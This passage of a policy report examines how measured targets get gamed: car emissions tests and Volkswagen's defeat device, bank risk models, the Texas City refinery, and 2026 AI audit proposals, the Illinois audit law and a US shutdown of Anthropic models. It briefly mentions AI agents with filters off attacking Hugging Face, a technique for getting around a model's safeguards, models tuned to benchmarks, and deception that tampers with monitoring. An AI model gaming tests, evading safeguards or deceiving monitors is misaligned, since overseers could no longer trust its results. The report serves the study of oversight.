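| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 168 | 27% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
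| 2014 | 123 | 166 | 35% |
| 2015 | 120 | 165 | 38% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

Official car emissions fell by 31% over the period, but emissions on the road fell by only 9%. Tietge and colleagues combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars and found similar results, with the gap between official and on-road emissions growing from 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. The ICCT has since revised its method, which lowers the figures slightly but doesn't change the trend.

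The timing fits Goodhart's law. The gap grew by 11 percentage points in the eight years before 2009, and by 20 points in the next six years, when carmakers had a binding target to meet. It stopped growing after 2015, when they had met that target and the next one was years away. For individual models, the gap also tended to jump when the carmaker launched a new version, which needed a new official test, and then level off.

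The ICCT (2017) checked two innocent explanations for the growing gap. The difference grew from 12 to 49 grams in the Spritmonitor data, so it was not just a constant difference that looked larger as the official figure shrank. Faster driving doesn't seem to explain the growth either. Drivers who described their style as economical had a smaller gap than those who described it as speedy, but the gap grew for both groups, and the share of each stayed about the same.

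Average car weight also rose by about 10% and engine power by 25% between 2011 and 2022, which cancelled out improvements in engines, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024). This helps explain why emissions on the road barely fell. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between laboratory and road emissions, since a heavier car should also emit more in the laboratory. The auditors blame that gap mainly on loopholes in the test.

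### Volkswagen's device

Volkswagen's fraud mainly concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which damage people's health. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking emissions standards. Volkswagen then admitted that it had installed a "defeat device" in 11 million diesel cars worldwide. This software turned the pollution controls on when it detected a laboratory test and off the rest of the time. In the United States, the company pleaded guilty to crimes including conspiracy and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

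The test rules allowed carmakers to choose favourable tyres, which did reduce fuel use a little. Volkswagen, by contrast, installed defeat devices, which kept emissions controls working during official tests and switched them off on the road. European law had banned defeat devices since 2007, but Transport & Environment, a campaign group, found that none of the national authorities questioned by the European Parliament had enforced the ban or checked cars outside the narrow official test.

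After the diesel emissions scandal, several European governments retested diesel cars on the road. Almost all recent models significantly exceeded the limits for nitrogen oxides, some by more than ten times. People breathed the excess pollution whether or not the carmaker had broken the law.

### What road tests and fuel meters changed

The EU responded by adding a test on public roads, in which a portable instrument measures nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Diesel cars built to the previous two standards had emitted about 800 and 450 milligrams per kilometre on average. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed the road test with 168 milligrams or less. The new test led carmakers to fit better exhaust-cleaning equipment, which accounted for most of the reduction.

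The road test has weaknesses too. Its first limit was more than twice the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams and looser than the 128 milligrams the European Commission had originally proposed. The test also excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, and the auditors warned in 2019 that carmakers might tune their cars to the conditions it covers.

The EU kept a laboratory test for carbon dioxide but made it more realistic. The new test lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres at higher speeds and takes optional equipment into account. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) estimates that the gap between test and real-world values for cars registered in 2018 was 30% on the old test and about 8% on the new one.

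Some of that improvement may have been temporary. The EU planned to base later targets on results from the new test, so carmakers now had a reason to report high emissions. When the Commission examined 114 vehicles, carmakers' declared values were about 4.5% above the measured ones on average, and up to 15% above. The Commission decided to calculate the starting point for the targets from the measured values instead. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) reports that the gap between official and real-world emissions, based on drivers' reports, nearly doubled from 7.7% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022. Inflated official figures make the gap look smaller, so part of this growth may have come from carmakers no longer inflating them.

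The European carmakers' association objected that drivers who report their fuel use do not fully represent all drivers, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. This is a fair objection, and there is now a better source. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a meter that records all the fuel they use and the distance they travel. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars:

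| Year of registration | Gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

For ordinary cars, the meters show a larger gap than the 11% or 12% Díaz and colleagues found in drivers' reports for the same years. The drivers' reports were unrepresentative, but they seem to have made carmakers look better by understating the gap. One likely reason is that company cars, whose drivers often don't pay for fuel, are rare on Spritmonitor.

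Plug-in hybrids have such a large gap between official and actual emissions because the official figure depends on a guess about how often people charge them. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes people drive it on the battery 80% of the time, its official figure is 30 grams. If they do so only 20% of the time, it emits 120 grams, four times as much. A carmaker can therefore get much closer to its emissions target by selling plug-in hybrids, even if the buyers never charge them.

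The EU adjusted this formula in 2025 and is due to do so again in 2027, but newmobility.news (2026) reported that a draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections. For cars in general, the Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose a method for using data from the meters to adjust carmakers' results from 2030. Until then, the data will mostly serve to measure the gap, without penalties for carmakers. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by 1%.

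### How a bank sets its own capital requirement

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Under the older international rules, a loan to a company generally required capital worth 8% of the loan, however risky the company was. This gave banks a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who pay more interest. The Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks with approved models estimate the risk themselves.

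For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within a year. A formula in the rules then works out the losses in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand, and sets the capital accordingly. For a loan of €1 million to a large company with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default, the formula gives these results:

| Bank's estimate of the yearly default risk | Capital required |
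| --- | --- |
| 0.25% | €39,600 |
| 1% | €73,900 |
| 2% | €91,900 |

If the true risk is 2% and the bank reports 1%, it needs €18,000 less capital for this loan. On €10 billion of similar loans, it needs €180 million less, which it can lend to someone else or pay to shareholders. The regulator uses the bank's estimate because the bank knows its borrowers much better, but this also means the bank can report a low estimate without being caught.

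### What happened to German loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used individual loan records to test whether German banks did this. Because banks adopted the new approach in stages, the paper could compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones at the same time. It could also compare the banks' estimates with the share of borrowers who later defaulted.

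In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues (2015) found that the estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The error in the example above is at the top of that range. Loans that banks made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, but required less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk.

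The financial crisis probably accounts for some of the error, because it began soon after the new rules took effect, and even a model built in good faith on data from better years would have underestimated defaults. But the crisis doesn't explain the higher interest rates, or why banks that stood to gain more from underreporting did more of it, as Behn and colleagues found. Large banks gained most overall, because the approach reduced their capital requirements and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted it.

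Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules might work better. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, kept the banks' models but limited how far they can reduce a bank's required capital. In 2010, it added a minimum ratio of capital to a bank's total exposures, whatever their estimated risk. In 2017, it agreed that a bank's total requirement can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard rules would require. If a bank's loans were all like the one in the example and it rated them at 0.25%, this floor would raise its required capital from €39,600 to €58,000 per million.

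The floor is a crude number that protects against errors in a more precise one. It works even if nobody can prove that the bank's estimate is wrong. The disadvantage is that a bank whose loans are as safe as it estimates also has to hold the extra capital.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped too much flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower. The tower's gauge could measure only the bottom few metres. It showed less than three metres of liquid, and falling, when the real level was about 48 metres. A separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed into a disposal system and shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed fifteen people in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured about 180.

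The refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever in the year before the explosion, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated it. American employers calculate this rate as the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. A site with 1,000 full-time employees and 20 injuries in a year has a rate of 2.0. If it puts handrails on its stairs and injuries drop to ten, the rate falls to 1.0. The site is safer, but its pipes and gauges are in the same condition as before.

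BP appointed an independent panel, led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to measure *process safety*, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions involving dangerous materials. BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

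Workplace injuries and explosions have different causes. Workers usually get hurt by slipping, falling, straining their backs or cutting their hands. These injuries are common enough for a manager to see within a year whether new gloves have helped. An explosion usually requires several failures in equipment and procedures, such as a corroded pipe, a broken alarm and a badly placed vent. Explosions are also rare. A refinery with a 1% chance of a major explosion each year has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one (0.99^20), so a clean record is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the Nimrod.

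Texas City had better evidence of the danger than its injury rate. The Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. A vapour cloud may need only a spark to cause a fatal explosion, but if it drifts away without igniting, it does not raise the injury rate.

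### Counting leaks and near misses

The Baker panel recommended that BP develop indicators designed for process safety. After a similar recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published a standard in April 2010 with four levels of indicator:

| Level | What a company counts | An example for a unit like the one at Texas City |
| --- | --- | --- |
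| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | Vapour escapes and explodes |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | A smaller amount escapes and nobody is hurt |
| 3 | Times when something tested the safeguards | Liquid in the tower rises above its safe limit |
| 4 | Whether the company maintains its safeguards | The test of the high-level alarm is overdue |

Levels 3 and 4 give the earliest warning, because a company can fix an alarm before anything leaks. But they are harder to compare between companies and easier to manipulate. A manager could reduce the Level 3 count by raising the safe limit, or clear overdue tests by doing them carelessly. The standard therefore called for public reporting of only Levels 1 and 2, so outsiders mostly learn about problems after something has escaped.

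Guidance published in 2006 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive partly addresses the problem of indicators that stop tracking danger. It recommends two indicators for each important safeguard, one for whether the company maintains it and one for whether it works when needed. If a refinery tests all its alarms on time but alarms keep failing during start-ups, something is wrong with the tests. If someone manipulates one of the two numbers, the mismatch becomes more obvious.

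Managers kept relying on the old indicators even when they had better ones. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss work. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people.

### When a better number was the remedy

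The car test clearly shows a shift in compliance, because the official figure improved for 15 years while an independent measure barely moved. The evidence from German banks suggests the same, although it covers a shorter period that included a financial crisis. Texas City was a different kind of failure, because the injury rate could be accurate and still be a poor guide to explosion risk, which it was never designed to measure. An AI benchmark can fail in either way, since a developer can tune a model to it or it can measure the wrong ability from the start.

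These failures need different fixes. If a company has learned to produce a good score, a regulator can reduce the company's control over the measurement, as the random checks on auditors did in Gujarat and as road tests and fuel meters do for cars. The capital floor leaves the estimate with the bank but reduces what the bank gains by estimating its risk too low. If the number measures the wrong thing, more honest reporting won't help, and someone has to find and count an event closer to the disaster.

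In all three industries, the people making these repairs kept using numbers. Without a number, the EU could not have set an average limit for a carmaker's whole range, and nobody could have shown that carmakers were exceeding it on the road. But as with audits, a better number changed conduct only when a bad result had consequences. Carmakers fitted better exhaust equipment because they could not sell a diesel car that failed the road test, but they have so far paid no penalty for the gap shown by the fuel meters.

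## Attempts to check the safeguards themselves

AI governance moved toward checking safeguards more directly in 2026. The EU had made a similar change for diesel cars, which became cleaner after it began measuring their exhaust on public roads instead of relying only on a laboratory test. In AI, researchers proposed audits of companies' systems and safeguards, Illinois made yearly audits compulsory, and the US government forced a company to withdraw two models. This is evidence against the idea that effort only moves away from safeguards and toward documents, though the Illinois audits are largely about documents too.

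### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts with access to confidential information should check leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how its managers decide whether to release a model.

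Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because an audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead. A public chatbot may refuse to help hackers while a version built for a single customer has weaker filters. A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without filters. It may also loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. They warn that audits can drift too, because auditors can easily end up examining "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant".

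They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with the option of turning off its filters; a few internal documents; the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents |
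| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff interviews | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | The company has done no secret training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
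| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; tests of the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors mostly find mistakes and carelessness, and they assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody can assume that, such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when the proposal came out, but it estimated that they might become feasible during 2027 if large investments began soon. In the meantime, it recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

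The difference between these two levels would have mattered in the Hugging Face incident. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public models could have been correct and still missed the danger, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test with their filters off. An AAL-2 auditor would have had a better chance of finding it, because OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May and an AAL-2 auditor should see records of earlier incidents. But the auditor would also have had to choose to sample internal tests.

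Outside reviewers have found problems that a published document would not have revealed. In 2026, an outside review found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring, and the company widened the monitoring's coverage.

Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But they acknowledge its limits and worry that it could become "a checkbox exercise".

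### What Illinois will audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law goes significantly further than the Californian and New York laws because it requires outside audits. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year. Illinois defines these developers by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California.

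The law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets these conditions for auditors:

- They must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- They can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't have one in them.
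- Their pay can't depend on what they find.

Auditors don't need a state licence, and accepted standards for auditing AI safety barely exist yet, so an auditor can largely decide what a proper audit involves. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and may hire a different one the next year. Paying for a good result is banned, but auditors can still fear losing a client, a fear that helped produce false pollution readings in Gujarat.

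The law firm Cooley describes the requirement as part of a shift "from transparency to verification" in the full title of Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). What the auditor verifies is mainly whether the developer did what it promised:

| Question | Does the auditor have to answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Has the developer published a safety framework on the ten required subjects? | Yes |
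| Did it follow the framework? | Yes |
| Do senior staff have the authority to carry it out? | Yes, as part of a detailed assessment of internal controls |
| Are the framework's thresholds strict enough? | No |
| Do the safeguards work? | Only where the developer has made a claim that depends on it |
| Did the developer report its critical safety incidents to the state? | No, because that duty is in a part of the law that the audit doesn't cover |

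The important question is whether safeguards work. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that professional testers will get past its biology filters in fewer than 1% of attempts. An auditor can't confirm that it kept this promise without looking at test results, and a good auditor would repeat some of the tests. The same part of the law bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so an auditor also has grounds to check a published claim that the filters are effective. But vague promises protect developers here, as they do in California. A developer that promised only "appropriate" filters could pass an audit with filters that fail half the time.

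Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The text doesn't mention running tests on a model, so a developer could argue that documents are enough. The developer can also require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the audit provisions, even the attorney general gets only the redacted version.

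The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as the first fine, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

The requirement still improves on California's law, which does not require anyone to inspect the company. An Illinois auditor should discover errors like those in the Nimrod's safety case, such as a framework that lists a monitoring system the developer never switched on.

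SB 315 also gives some support to the view that documents come first and stricter rules follow. Illinois copied much of California's SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident, and added the yearly audits that California's legislators had dropped. The auditor can check the company against its safety framework, but the framework doesn't provide a standard for judging whether the company is safe.

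### Early access for the US government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

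Officials test the model themselves, which assesses the danger much more directly than reading a system card does. The tests cover only hacking, though, and the order does not require a developer to fix anything the officials find.

Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours.

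According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

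The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A group of government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic expected the classifier to block harmless coding requests more often too.

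The intervention's coverage would be hard to improve on. Within hours, it stopped people from using the models, and within three weeks it had led to a changed safeguard that a government body had tested. It was also easy to administer, since an official could check compliance by trying to log in.

### Why outsiders could not judge the shutdown

The government didn't publish the facts needed to judge whether the shutdown made anyone safer. If the technique could have helped an attacker disable a power grid, 18 days without two AI models was a minor loss by comparison. But if it only found flaws that anyone could find with another company's model, the order cut off hundreds of millions of people without protecting anyone. It may even have hurt some of them, because people also use these models to find and fix flaws in their own software. The think tank CEPA noted that the American and British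 governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The new technique may have exposed a weakness that they missed, or the government may have changed its mind about how much risk to accept.

The legal tool made review harder because the Commerce Department can require a licence for certain exports by sending a company a confidential letter, without consulting the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict computer chip sales to particular buyers in China, but that the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

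Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to all foreign nationals. The letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as an export. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued over this on 23 June. A court could decide that question without deciding whether the models were dangerous.

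Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the order unjustified, but it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein similarly argues that Congress needs to set standards and a defined process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies. A proportionate order might have required Anthropic to block one kind of request while leaving the rest of the model running.

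### An unpublished framework

The shutdown may have made "voluntary" government requests harder to refuse. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which argues that companies can't freely refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also concluded that the order created a compulsory approval system in practice. The two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics, so the complaint isn't simply partisan.

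Officials reportedly finished the framework for early access in early August but did not publish it. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, wrote that it would exclude models that anyone can download. This would be a large gap, because nobody can recall a downloaded model or add a filter to it from a distance. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

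Some secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and criminals could learn which attacks to try. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the rules for using them, including how capable a model must be for the rules to apply, who decides to delay a release, and how a company can appeal.

Semafor pointed out that regulators don't use secret tests for medicines or cars, but suggested that the government might not have much of a method to keep secret yet. If so, the problem is partly that the science is young, which would be a reason to publish the draft rules and let outside experts improve them.

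### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act gives officials similar powers but sets clearer limits on them. The European Commission's AI Office can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. If these are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a particular model.

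If an evaluation raises serious, well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fine for refusing access or ignoring such a measure can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine. A developer in Anthropic's position would therefore know what it was accused of and have a defined way to challenge a penalty. The process would probably be slower, a disadvantage if the danger were real and immediate.

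The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August, so there has been little time to see how officials will use their powers. The number of evaluations they run is worth tracking. If they only ever request documents, despite having the power to test models, that would be a good example of drift, even with the law unchanged.

### What checking costs

Money is probably the smallest obstacle. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a developer that only just qualifies as large under the Illinois law.

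People who can check safeguards are hard to find. An auditing firm needs specialists in hacking, biology, model testing and corporate governance, and Brundage and colleagues expect that many firms will have to subcontract some of this work. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. This would make audits more independent but reduce the supply of auditors, since the people who know where to look for problems have often worked for a developer.

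Auditors also need to see the material that thieves and competitors most want, such as model weights and security plans. The proposal borrows solutions from company mergers and other fields. For example, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. Auditors must also keep their tests secret, because a company that can see them can prepare its model for them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried out a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that the public doesn't use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

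A company could still pay for its own AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit, but someone else would have to pay for an AAL-3 audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. Illinois has neither outside funding for audits nor a body that oversees the auditors.

Audits also take time, and AI companies change their products quickly. The 30 days in Trump's executive order would be enough for some AAL-1 audits but not for AAL-2 audits, which take months. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, which could come out after the main model it examined had been replaced. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Under the proposal, auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, examine new models and serious incidents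 as they happen, and use software to monitor filters and settings continuously for changes.
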